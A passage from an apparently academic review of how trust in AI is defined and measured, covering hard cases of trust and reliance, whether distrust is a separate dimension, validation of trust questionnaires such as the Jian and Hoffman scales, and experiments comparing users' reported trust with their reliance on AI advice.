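Agreement is also a poor guide to whether trust is deserved. Löfström and colleagues advise that users should not trust a model's predictions more than its accuracy justifies. If the software is right in 80 cases out of 100, a doctor who accepts 80 of its predictions has followed the advice, but those 80 could include all 20 errors.

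### Four hard cases

A bank clerk who must follow a credit-scoring system she distrusts will approve or reject every applicant as it recommends. If trust were measured as agreement, she would appear to trust the system completely, but Mayer and colleagues would not call this trust. They observe that an employee may cooperate with a colleague he doesn't trust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or because he has no alternative. The clerk has little to lose if the bank bears the losses from bad loans, and if her manager blames her for them, she is vulnerable without being willing. In both situations she relies on the system without trusting it. To exclude such cases, Miller requires that any test of demonstrated trust (trust inferred from a choice to rely on a system) give participants a real option not to rely on it.

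A doctor who trusts the flu software but orders a laboratory test because a mistake could kill her patient is harder to classify. Mayer and colleagues count monitoring as not taking a risk. In their model, the doctor may trust the software as much as ever, but she checks because the risk she perceives is greater than her trust. Kearns describes checking as what people do when they fail to trust, and gives the example of a parent who looks at the security cameras during a weekend away. By that reasoning, the test is evidence that the doctor has stopped trusting the software. Mayer and colleagues' account fits this case better because it explains why she would accept the software's advice about a healthy adult, without assuming that her opinion of the software changes from patient to patient.

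Whether she relied on the software depends on how broadly one defines reliance. She took its output into account when she ordered the test, which counts as reliance for Visser and colleagues, but she did not simply accept it. An experimenter who counted only accepted predictions would record that she did not rely on the software, and might wrongly infer that she distrusted it.

In the third case, a user accepts a wrong answer because its explanation is fluent. He trusts the answer, agrees with it and relies on it. If only the fluency persuaded him, his trust is unwarranted, because a worse model with equally fluent explanations would have persuaded him too. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

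However, the wrong answer doesn't by itself show that his trust was unwarranted. He may trust the system because it has been right in 95 of the last 100 cases, and a contract to be right that often allows for some mistakes. Researchers could not tell from a single trust rating, taken after he reads the explanation, whether the prose or the record impressed him. Fluency alone also cannot produce intrinsic trust, which requires him to understand how the model reasoned, because a fluent explanation can still misdescribe the model.

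Finally, a user may agree with a model because he had already reached the same answer. He trusts the model by Löfström and colleagues' literal definition, but his agreement involves no trust by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because he doesn't depend on the model and loses nothing through its actions. If he would have reconsidered after a disagreement, he does depend on the model as a second opinion, although a record of their matching answers would look the same. Jacovi and colleagues also argue that experiments which ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

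Many tasks in explanation research have this problem. Jacovi and colleagues examined the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models. They asked whether each task took people much effort, defined as roughly a few minutes of reading, and whether a mistake would have any undesirable consequence. Only two or three of the seven met both conditions. They measured effort by text length, which is crude, and they acknowledge that an easy task may also require trust when the stakes are high.

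### Whether distrust is a separate dimension

People often think of trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, with distrust being a low level of trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) contrasts this view with a two-dimensional one, in which trust and distrust can each be high or low and a person can feel both at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, a proponent of the two-dimensional view, associated distrust with strong negative emotions and trust with calm.

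Visser and colleagues take the two-dimensional view mainly from a 1998 paper by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies. In that account, trust comes from expecting beneficial actions and distrust from expecting harmful ones. A person with low trust lacks hope and confidence, while a person with high distrust is wary and vigilant. Someone high in both pursues the opportunities a relationship offers while monitoring its risks, much like the doctor who believes in the software and still orders the test.

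Visser and colleagues apply this to explainable AI because they want to prevent over-reliance, where people follow a system when it is wrong. Reducing trust would make people rely less on wrong outputs, but also on right ones. Users need to be able to recognise reasons not to rely on a particular output. Mayer and colleagues' concept of trust does not include this ability, since they define trust without regard to whether the person can monitor the other party. Visser and colleagues suggest that the vigilance Lewicki and colleagues associate with distrust could provide it, and they connect this vigilance with ideas such as "healthy distrust". They add that explainable AI researchers have neglected distrust because they built on automation studies that drew on Mayer and colleagues' model.

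The main objection to treating trust and distrust as two separate dimensions is that this view depends more on theory than on tests. Visser and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Rusk's (2018) observation that few researchers have tried to settle the question empirically and Vaske's (2016) criticism that work on the two-dimensional view mostly repeats common-sense assumptions. But they also credit several researchers, including Vaske, with evidence that trust and distrust are separate, so they leave the strength of the evidence unclear. In AI research, Scharowski and Perrig (2023) report in *Distrust in (X)AI* that answers to one trust questionnaire separate into two factors, but they ask whether this is only because some questions are reverse-coded.

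A simpler explanation of how trust and distrust can coexist is that they can also apply to different tasks. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and that it will crash on long ones. They interpret this as trust in one contract and distrust in another. A separate scale for each task would describe Hoffman's attitude without a second dimension. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish distrust from an absence of trust, because distrust involves a belief that the system will fail. A doctor who has never heard of the flu software has no such belief, so she neither trusts nor distrusts it. But nobody can both accept and refuse the same vulnerability, so their definitions do not allow a person to trust and distrust a system over the same contract in the same context.

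Vigilance also differs from the ability to find errors. A doctor who suspects every diagnosis will reject many correct ones, and Visser and colleagues recognise that blind distrust leads to under-reliance. The case for explanations that encourage distrust is therefore strongest when they direct it at wrong outputs, as when highlighting the snow made it clear that the wolf classifier was bad. Such explanations would be useful even if distrust were just low trust.

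### What the surveys' claims require

No single meaning of "trust" makes all the common claims about it true. The table lists the meaning that each one requires.

| Claim | What "trust" has to mean |
|---|---|
| Trust is subjective and therefore hard to measure | An attitude, since anyone can observe agreement and reliance |
| Complete trust in an imperfect model is hazardous | Agreement that leads to reliance, since an attitude does no harm until someone acts on it |
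| Trust is among the most important criteria for success | An attitude if success means that people choose to use the system; warranted trust if it means that they use it well |
| Explanations increase trust | An attitude, though the increase is an improvement only if the trust is warranted |
| People will not use a model they do not trust | An attitude, and only where use is voluntary |
| Trust is how well users tell right predictions from wrong ones and act on the difference | Selective reliance, which is a skill and not an attitude |

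Löfström and colleagues call trust both subjective and hazardous in their entry on plain trust. These claims can't both hold under one definition, because if trust is agreement, it isn't subjective, and if it is only an attitude, it isn't hazardous until it affects what people do.

The word "trust" is sometimes used for something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of a trusted system, aircraft collision avoidance, may involve only confidence. Mayer and colleagues take this distinction from Luhmann, for whom people are confident when they do not consider the alternatives, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon, and trust when they choose one course of action over others despite the possibility of disappointment. A pilot who never thinks about the collision system has confidence in it in Luhmann's sense. Trustworthiness is also sometimes confused with trust. Visser and colleagues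 point out that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in one of the fifteen surveys, describe trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended, which is a description of trust. Someone using that description could ask users for their opinion and report the answer as a property of the machine.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' definition of trust is close to what Mayer and colleagues call perceived ability and class as a cause of trust. A doctor might therefore rate the flu software as highly competent and still be unwilling to depend on it. Mayer and colleagues agree that trust is the hardest part of their model to measure, but they attribute this to the difficulty of separating a willingness to be vulnerable from actually being vulnerable, not to trust being subjective. They propose asking about the willingness directly, in a survey or by a similar method.

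## Whether a subjective criterion can be measured

The standard way to measure trust is now to ask people about it, as Mayer and colleagues proposed. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. But Löfström and colleagues write that comparing explanation methods seems almost impossible when researchers concentrate on subjective criteria such as trust.

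### The argument from subjectivity

Löfström and colleagues do not spell out how subjectivity makes trust hard to measure. The most natural version of the argument is this:

1. Trust is a state of mind.
2. Researchers can learn about a state of mind only from what a person reports or does.
3. Reports vary with the person and the setting.
4. Researchers therefore cannot compare explanation methods by their trust scores.

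Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and an attitude is a state of mind. Scharowski and colleagues adopt that definition and conclude that a study that records only reliance has not measured trust.

Researchers also depend on reports and behaviour to measure trust, but the same is true of mood, anxiety and political opinion, which psychologists measure routinely. Scharowski and colleagues themselves used a questionnaire on positive and negative mood from 1988. The argument is persuasive partly because "subjective" can mean either that something exists in a person's mind or that the verdict depends on who is judging. A doctor's trust in the flu software is subjective in the first sense, but her score doesn't depend on who is judging, since any two researchers who add up her answers will get the same total. Psychologists call this property objectivity and expect it of any good questionnaire.

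Subjectivity cannot be the only reason trust is hard to measure, because some subjective criteria have established measures. Explanation satisfaction is as subjective as trust, yet Löfström and colleagues kept it on their meta-survey's list of quantifiable criteria and report that researchers measure it with rating scales. They found no such method for users' curiosity and expectations, which are also subjective.

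Reports vary with the person and the setting, but some of that variation is what the researcher wants to detect. If one explanation method makes doctors trust the software more than another does, the doctors' reports should differ. The unwanted variation comes from differences such as one doctor being more cautious than her colleagues. Random assignment deals with much of this, because cautious and trusting people are spread across the groups by chance and their differences tend to cancel out as the groups grow. If individual scores on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.3, two groups of ten people will typically differ by about 0.6 of a point through chance alone, and two groups of 200 by about 0.13. That standard deviation is close to what Scharowski and colleagues found among people who had watched the same well-behaved AI. Löfström and colleagues complain that many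 evaluations use few participants. This is a good reason to worry about those evaluations, but more participants would solve the problem.

The conclusion therefore doesn't hold when researchers test two explanation methods in the same experiment, with the same questionnaire and randomly assigned users. It is much more plausible when the results come from separate experiments. If one team tests its method on radiologists and another tests a different method on students, with different tasks and questions, we can learn little about the methods from the difference between their trust scores. Löfström and colleagues partly have this situation in mind, since they object that each researcher chooses a criterion alone. Shared procedures would make such results easier to compare, whether or not the criterion is subjective.

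### The difficulties that remain

People tend to group several real problems with different causes under the word "subjective". Most of these problems would also affect a criterion that did not depend on anyone's mental state.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.59 between people's trust in generative AI and their knowledge of it, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Two samples with different levels of knowledge may therefore give different trust scores for the same system. A more serious problem would arise if two groups with the same trust used the questionnaire differently, for example because one of them avoided extreme answers. Psychologists check for this by testing measurement invariance, which means testing whether the questions relate to one another in the same way in each group. The paper reports that its questionnaire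 worked comparably across national and gender groups, although it did not meet the strict criterion that trust should be equally spread out in each group.

Trust also changes with experience, but most questionnaire studies measure it only once. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, asked people about their trust after a single piece of advice. They suggest that later studies repeat the questions after several pieces of advice and check whether the scores track the AI's accuracy.

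Trust as Lee and See define it requires vulnerability, but laboratory tasks usually involve no risk for the participants. The participants in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment only watched videos of AI systems. On average, they rated the risk of a car that seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at 89 on a scale from 0 to 100, but they were not in the car or on the crossing. Kopka and colleagues used descriptions of patients rather than people with symptoms of their own. They explain that making someone with acute symptoms consult an AI and fill in several questionnaires would raise ethical concerns.

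Many of the instruments are also untested. Scharowski and colleagues report that researchers often ask a single question or write their own questionnaire, which they use in only one study. Those who borrow an established questionnaire tend to change it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the wording, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few researchers check the altered version, although such changes can affect the answers, because people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called.

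Trust scores have no agreed threshold, but neither do fidelity scores, and fidelity is not considered subjective. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that answered every question correctly received an average trust score of 4.57 out of 7, and a car that drove faultlessly received 4.10. Both scores are above the scale's midpoint of 4, but both systems would have failed if the pass mark had been 5.

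### How researchers build and check a questionnaire

Untested instruments are the easiest of these problems to fix, because psychologists have standard ways of testing them. Kopka and colleagues, for example, wanted to measure how much members of the public trust a particular piece of health advice from an AI. They began by defining trust as a willingness to follow the advice because one expects it to help.

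The next step is to write items, the statements that people will rate. Kopka and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, draft 60, some about expectations and some about feelings. Software then removed items that were nearly identical or did not group consistently with others, which left 28. To check content validity, meaning whether the items match the definition, ten researchers judged whether each was relevant. Kopka and colleagues kept the ten items that at least nine of them approved. Thirty members of the public then rated how clear the items were.

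Five of the final items concern trust, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice". The other five concern distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks". People respond on a scale from 1 to 5, and their score is the average of their answers. Using several items is safer than using one because misreading one question has less effect on an average of five.

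To test the questionnaire, Kopka and colleagues gave each of 385 people in the United Kingdom one of 27 descriptions of a patient. The participants decided whether the case called for emergency care, an ordinary appointment or waiting at home. They then read advice from an AI, decided again and rated their trust.

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is. Researchers most often report internal consistency, which *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the degree to which the items for one factor measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If the answers to each item are about equally spread out, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

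α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The five trust items in the health-advice scale had an average correlation of 0.75, which gives an alpha of 3.75 / 4, or 0.94. Kopka and colleagues report the same figure and treat any alpha above 0.75 as acceptable.

A high alpha shows that the items are consistent with one another, but not that they measure trust. Five questions about whether a doctor likes the colours on the screen might also produce a high alpha. Alpha also rises when the items ask almost the same question in different words. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that their high correlations suggest a narrow scale, which measures one part of trust consistently and may miss others.

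Factor analysis examines how many separate things a questionnaire measures. It assumes that people's answers correlate because they share an unobserved cause, called a factor. Each item has a loading, which is the strength of its connection to the factor. If one factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between any two items should equal the product of their loadings:

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ λⱼ

If the items belong to two different factors, the product also includes the correlation between those factors, φ:

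rᵢⱼ = λᵢ φ λⱼ

Researchers use exploratory analysis to look for the number of factors that best describes the answers, and confirmatory analysis to test how well a proposed structure reproduces the correlations among those answers.

Researchers judge that match with several statistics. The standardised root mean squared residual (SRMR) is roughly the average gap between predicted and actual correlations. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) also measures misfit, but adjusts for the model's complexity. Lower values of both are better. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the items are uncorrelated, and a value near 1 is good.

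Validity, the degree to which the questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure, needs evidence from outside the questionnaire. Scores should correlate with scores from related instruments and hardly at all with unrelated qualities. Kopka and colleagues' trust scores correlated at 0.67 with an older trust scale and at 0.53 with a general tendency to trust technology, but at only 0.19 with how smooth people found the text and at zero with how much effort the task took. Researchers may also test criterion validity, which is whether the scores relate to an outcome they ought to predict, such as following the AI's advice.

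### The Jian and Hoffman scales

The older scale in that comparison comes from Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, who published it in 2000 for automated systems in general. It is by far the most common trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. People rate each of its twelve items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven items are positive, including "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system".

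Jian and colleagues found correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 between ratings of trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale. Researchers who accept this reverse the answers to the negative items, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve answers. Others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust. Two papers that use the Jian scale can therefore report different quantities.

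Some of the items fit the definition of trust poorly. One is "I am familiar with the system", but a doctor may be very familiar with software because it keeps failing. Others, such as "The system is reliable", describe the machine's qualities, so they measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. Kopka and colleagues, following an argument by Schlicker and colleagues, think most existing scales have this fault. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, the 2024 preprint of their study, Scharowski and colleagues likewise concede that the Jian scale may measure a related concept, such as trustworthiness, instead of trust.

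In 2023, Robert Hoffman and colleagues published a shorter trust scale for explainable AI. They took its eight items from earlier scales, including Jian's. People rate each item from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). The only negative item is "I am wary of the tool". Another, "The outputs of the tool are very predictable", is about predictability, which Mayer and colleagues distinguish from trust. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Hoffman and colleagues provided no statistical evidence that the scale was valid.

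### Testing the scales on trustworthy and untrustworthy AI

Scharowski and colleagues tested both scales with AI, registering their hypotheses and methods before they collected data. They recruited 1,500 people in the United States through an online platform and kept 1,485 after checking for careless answers. Each participant watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car, in which one system behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a pedestrian without seeming to slow down.

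After each video, the participants filled in the trust scales, with "AI" in place of "system" or "tool", and questionnaires on their mood and their trust in that situation. This produced 2,970 sets of answers. The table compares how well different structures fit the answers. The cutoffs in the headings are those Scharowski and colleagues adopted, and the figures for the Hoffman scale come from the preprint.

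| Structure | RMSEA (below 0.06) | SRMR (0.08 or less) | CFI (0.95 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale, one factor | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Jian scale, separate trust and distrust factors | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |
| Hoffman scale, one factor | 0.073 | 0.021 | 0.986 |

The single factor that Jian and colleagues intended fails on all three statistics because it also has to account for the positive items, and so underestimates how similarly people answer the negative ones. With one factor, the first two negative items have loadings of 0.59 and 0.48, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between them. With a separate distrust factor, their loadings are 0.74 and 0.68, which implies a correlation of about 0.50.

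The two-factor structure fits better, but it still misses the cutoff for RMSEA by a wide margin. In the preprint, a two-factor version with two items removed was tested on each video separately, and its fit was inadequate for three of the four. The Hoffman scale did well on nearly every statistic for every video.

Both scales were reliable, with an alpha of 0.94 for Jian's trust items, 0.88 for the distrust items and 0.95 for the Hoffman scale. In the preprint, the Hoffman scale correlated at 0.93 with six of Jian's trust items. Kopka and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.90 as a sign that two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing, so by their standard the two scales are nearly interchangeable as measures of trust.

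The scores also responded strongly to the AI's behaviour. Average trust on the Jian scale was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one. Distrust was higher for the bad versions, rising from 2.31 to 4.81 for the chatbot and from 2.90 to 4.95 for the car. Whether the AI behaved well or badly accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in trust scores. This is direct evidence that reports of trust do not vary too much from person to person to be informative. However, the contrast was extreme, since two explanations of the same flu diagnosis would differ far less than a chatbot that can count and one that cannot. The experiment does not establish whether the scales could detect such a small difference.

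Scharowski and colleagues recommend that researchers using the Jian scale with AI average the seven positive items into a trust score and the five negative items, without reversing them, into a distrust score. Researchers should report the two scores separately rather than combine them, partly because a low combined score could come from a user who distrusts the AI or from one who knows nothing about it. They should also check how the scale performs in their own data before interpreting the scores. In the preprint, Scharowski and colleagues also advised leaving out the items on familiarity and wariness, but the published version keeps all twelve items.

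For the Hoffman scale, the preprint recommends reverse-scoring the one negative item and averaging all eight. It notes that the result measures only trust, so researchers who want to know whether people actively distrust a bad system need another measure.

### A second factor or a side effect of wording

The distrust factor may still be the artefact of wording that Scharowski and Perrig suspected. In the Jian scale, every distrust item is negative and every trust item is positive. People sometimes misread or ignore negative statements, and these lapses affect all the negative items together. A factor analysis can then find two factors even if people have only one attitude. Researchers have found such false factors in questionnaires about how easy software is to use and how attractive websites look.

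Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their result, but reply that the researchers who studied those other questionnaires had no theoretical reason to expect two factors, whereas theorists of trust have long argued that distrust is distinct from trust. This is a reason to take a distrust factor seriously if one appears. But one would appear whether distrust is distinct or the wording produced the factor, so finding it cannot show which explanation is right.

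Scharowski and colleagues also interpret their mood results as support for treating trust and distrust as two distinct attitudes. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, the two scores should have correlations of the same size, with opposite signs, with any third measure. But positive mood correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, while negative mood correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust.

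Some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, and this habit could produce the same pattern. It makes any two unreversed scores rise and fall together, which strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones. For both kinds of mood, the positive correlation is the stronger of the pair. The mood results are therefore compatible with either two attitudes or one attitude plus a mild tendency to choose high numbers.

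The correlation between the trust and distrust scores was −0.70, much weaker than Jian and colleagues had found. Even this overstates the connection, because it pools people who watched videos of very good AI with people who watched videos of very bad AI, and that contrast pushed the two scores in opposite directions. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the correlation among people who watched the same video was about −0.46. The negative items measure something that the positive ones do not, which could be distrust or a response to wording.

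Researchers could get better evidence by separating wording from content, adding trust items in negative form such as "I am not confident in the AI". If people answer these like the other trust items, the distrust factor is probably real. If they answer them like the distrust items, the factor is probably a result of wording. The Hoffman scale cannot be used to test this because it has only one negative item, too few to form a factor.

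The practical advice is the same on either account, because an average of all twelve items would mix trust with something else and so be hard to interpret.

### Newer instruments

Scharowski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had validated a trust questionnaire for AI. Researchers have since worked on several, and Kopka and colleagues' is the most specialised. Its two-factor structure fits well, with an RMSEA of 0.07 and a CFI of 0.98. Alpha is 0.94 for trust and 0.93 for distrust. A short version has four items and is meant for researchers who would otherwise ask a single untested question.

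This result does little to settle the dispute about wording. Kopka and colleagues told the language model to write separate items for trust and distrust, and all the distrust items describe something unpleasant, such as feeling tense or uneasy. The two factors also correlated so strongly (−0.84) that Kopka and colleagues tested a single-factor model as well, which fitted worse.

Kopka and colleagues also claim that a scale written for one use is better at predicting what people do. Among the 146 participants who had initially disagreed with the AI, trust scores on their scale correlated at 0.35 with switching to its advice, compared with 0.24 for the Jian scale. The margins of error overlap considerably (0.20 to 0.49 and 0.09 to 0.39), so the advantage is plausible but unproven. The sample came entirely from the United Kingdom, and Kopka and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance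 or check whether the items work the same way for people of different ages or levels of education.

Other recent scales divide trust differently. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* separates trust based on thinking from trust based on feeling. As evidence that the two differ, it reports that people's cognitive flexibility was related to only one of them, but the correlation was 0.07, too weak to prove much. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* finds four factors: feelings of trust, trust in competence, benevolence together with integrity, and perceived risk.

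The last of these scales keeps benevolence and integrity together, and a re-test of another questionnaire suggests that people hardly distinguish them in AI. Choung and colleagues built their eleven-item Trust in AI Scale in 2023 around ability, benevolence and integrity, three qualities similar to those of Mayer and colleagues. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested whether answers to the scale separate into these three factors. The benevolence and integrity factors had a correlation of 0.966, so the researchers merged them, leaving two factors. Reliability was excellent, at 0.94 and 0.95, but the model fit poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.106, about as poor as for the two-factor version of the Jian scale.

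These disagreements come partly from the method. Factor analysis can find only what the items cover, so a questionnaire without questions about risk will never yield a risk factor. The number of factors in a scale therefore reflects how its designers define trust as well as how respondents think about it. Until researchers agree on a definition, two scales can pass every statistical test and still measure different things.

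Researchers who write their own questions can at least test them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) used a five-item rating and reported its internal consistency and a confirmatory factor analysis. All the loadings were above the paper's cutoff of 0.4. That cutoff is lenient, because an item with a loading of 0.4 shares only 16 per cent of its variation with the factor.

### Whether the trust is deserved

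Even a perfect trust scale would measure only the user. If a doctor rates her trust in the flu software at 6 out of 7, the software may be excellent, or it may be poor and she has not noticed. Scharowski and colleagues could tell that low trust was the right response to the bad chatbot because they had chosen its answers themselves. They could not have learned this from the questionnaire.

Their participants also had an unusually easy task, since anyone can see that 50 is not bigger than 5,000. A patient who reads a confident but mistaken diagnosis usually has no such easy way to spot the error. Kopka and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shekar and colleagues that found people often trusted medical advice from an AI more than advice from doctors, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong. A valid questionnaire would accurately record that trust as a high score.

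## Whether people act on the trust they report

A patient who gives a mistaken diagnosis a high trust score is harmed only if he acts on it. Researchers often assume that people act on the trust they report. If an explanation makes doctors report more trust in the flu software, these researchers expect the doctors to follow its advice more often, and some also expect better decisions. Experiments that record both ratings and decisions can test these expectations. They need to include both good and bad advice, because a doctor who follows good advice more often may also follow more bad advice.

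### Two explanations of a meal

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test with photographs of food. For each of 24 meals, participants decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Its explanation was either four photographs of meals it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

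The researchers kept the answers of 102 people, 65 of whom saw explanations. Each of the 65 saw ingredient lists for half of the meals and photographs for the other half, and rated the statement "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.68 with the lists and 3.44 with the photographs. But when the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 48 per cent of the time with the lists, compared with 63 per cent with the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results. They conclude that ratings of trust should complement measures of performance, not replace them.

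Because each question had only two possible answers, the same figures show how often participants followed the AI. With the ingredient lists, they followed 81 per cent of the right recommendations and 52 per cent of the wrong ones. With the photographs, the figures were 78 and 37 per cent. Although participants' ratings were a bad guide to whether they would notice errors, they were a fair guide to reliance, since participants followed the AI somewhat more often with the explanation they said they trusted more.

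Buçinca and colleagues also gave 183 people a simplified task of the kind that Doshi-Velez and Kim call human-grounded. Participants learned the true fat content of each meal and had to predict the AI's answer. They trusted the AI more with the photographs (3.55) than with the lists (3.40), the reverse of the result in the real task. Trust ratings from a simplified task can therefore fail to predict even trust ratings in the real one. The researchers then asked eleven people to do the real task while thinking aloud, and nine said they trusted the photographs more. The researchers suspect that talking made these participants study the explanations more closely.

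*Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), an experiment by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues at the University of Basel, measured trust and reliance separately. MMI Basel, a lab at the university, reports that transparency seems to have different effects depending on whether researchers measure trust as an attitude or as behaviour. In his dissertation, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Scharowski warns that results can look contradictory when researchers use the word "trust" for both. His example is a 2019 paper by Lai and Tan, who defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people follow the machine's prediction.

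### Full and brief explanations in code review

More recent work suggests that an explanation can raise reported trust yet make people follow the system less. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience each reviewed nine proposed changes to Python programs and accepted or rejected them. A language model, GPT-4o, recommended a decision on every change.

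For three of the changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw between five and ten written comments that gave the model's reasons. The last three came with the same kind of comments and highlighted passages of code. Participants could point at a passage to read a detailed explanation of the related comment. After each set of three, they filled in Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale without its one negative item.

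| What participants saw | Average trust (1 to 5) | Decisions that matched the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 68 of 102 (67%) |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 91 of 102 (89%) |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 79 of 102 (77%) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations make a system seem more credible but also give people more to object to. Participants had to justify each decision in writing. Every answer that expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or uncertainty about it, came from the condition with detailed explanations. One participant overrode the AI because its argument seemed to contradict its recommendation.

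But the evidence for this divergence is weak. It depends on the difference between the last two rows of the table, and neither the higher trust (p = 0.28) nor the lower agreement (p = 0.06) is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A programming mistake also made some code changes appear in some conditions more often than intended, so part of the difference may come from the code changes themselves. Gao and colleagues therefore present their explanation as a hypothesis. They also compared averages across conditions, which cannot show whether the participants who reported the most trust were the ones who agreed with the AI most often.

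### Errors in a chain of reasoning

For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected three answers from each participant so they could compare individuals. They studied chain-of-thought explanations, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a short text about a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

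The workers first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
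| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Agreement with the verdict correlated with trust at 0.82, while reporting an error correlated at −0.29 with agreement and −0.45 with trust. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that trust depends mainly on whether people agree with the verdict, and that those who agree look less closely at the reasoning. But sensible users should also trust a system less once they find a mistake in its reasoning, which would produce the same negative correlations. The worrying result is that about six in ten people did not notice that a step was missing, and trust in that condition was only 0.37 of a point lower than for intact reasoning. Even so, Park and colleagues' phrase "blind trust" is too strong, since average trust was below the scale's midpoint of 4 even when the reasoning was intact.

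Reported trust and behaviour diverged most clearly when the tone of the model's reasoning varied. When the model used confident phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that a worker would report an error fell by about 40 per cent compared with neutral wording, but trust ratings did not change. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed this effect.

### Choosing the AI over oneself

Park and colleagues' workers rated their agreement with the verdict but never had to act on it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) share the doubts about self-report scales raised by Miller and by Jacovi and colleagues. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, they therefore recorded choices, judging trust by whether people were willing to let the AI decide.

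The study's 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI. One group received no explanations, and another received scores for how much each feature of the house mattered. The other two groups received counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the AI to predict a different price. A point counterfactual gives one alternative value for a feature, such as a particular floor area, while an interval counterfactual gives a range. After two rounds of practice, participants chose for each house whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it.

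The group with interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01), while the other two groups did not. This does not show that intervals work better than the other explanations, because the comparison is with the control group. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features, and all four groups then chose the AI in most cases and at similar rates.

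Men chose the AI less often than women, even after Röber and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. A researcher predicting these choices from a 2025 questionnaire study by Russo and colleagues would have expected the opposite, because women in that study reported more anxiety about AI and less positive attitudes towards it than men did. The comparison is only suggestive because the attitudes and the choices come from different samples.

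### The average effect on reported trust

Explanations may have little effect on reported trust, even if they change behaviour. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, estimated the size of the effect on reported trust by meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average. They searched for work published between 2017 and 2024, found 1,305 records and kept the 90 studies that reported the necessary statistics.

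Atf and Lewis report an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218, though they give the average as 0.194 elsewhere in the paper. Squaring the correlation shows that just under 4 per cent of the variation in trust goes with differences in explainability. The relationship is weak on the scale they adopt, where a moderate correlation starts at 0.3, although they call it "moderate" in their abstract.

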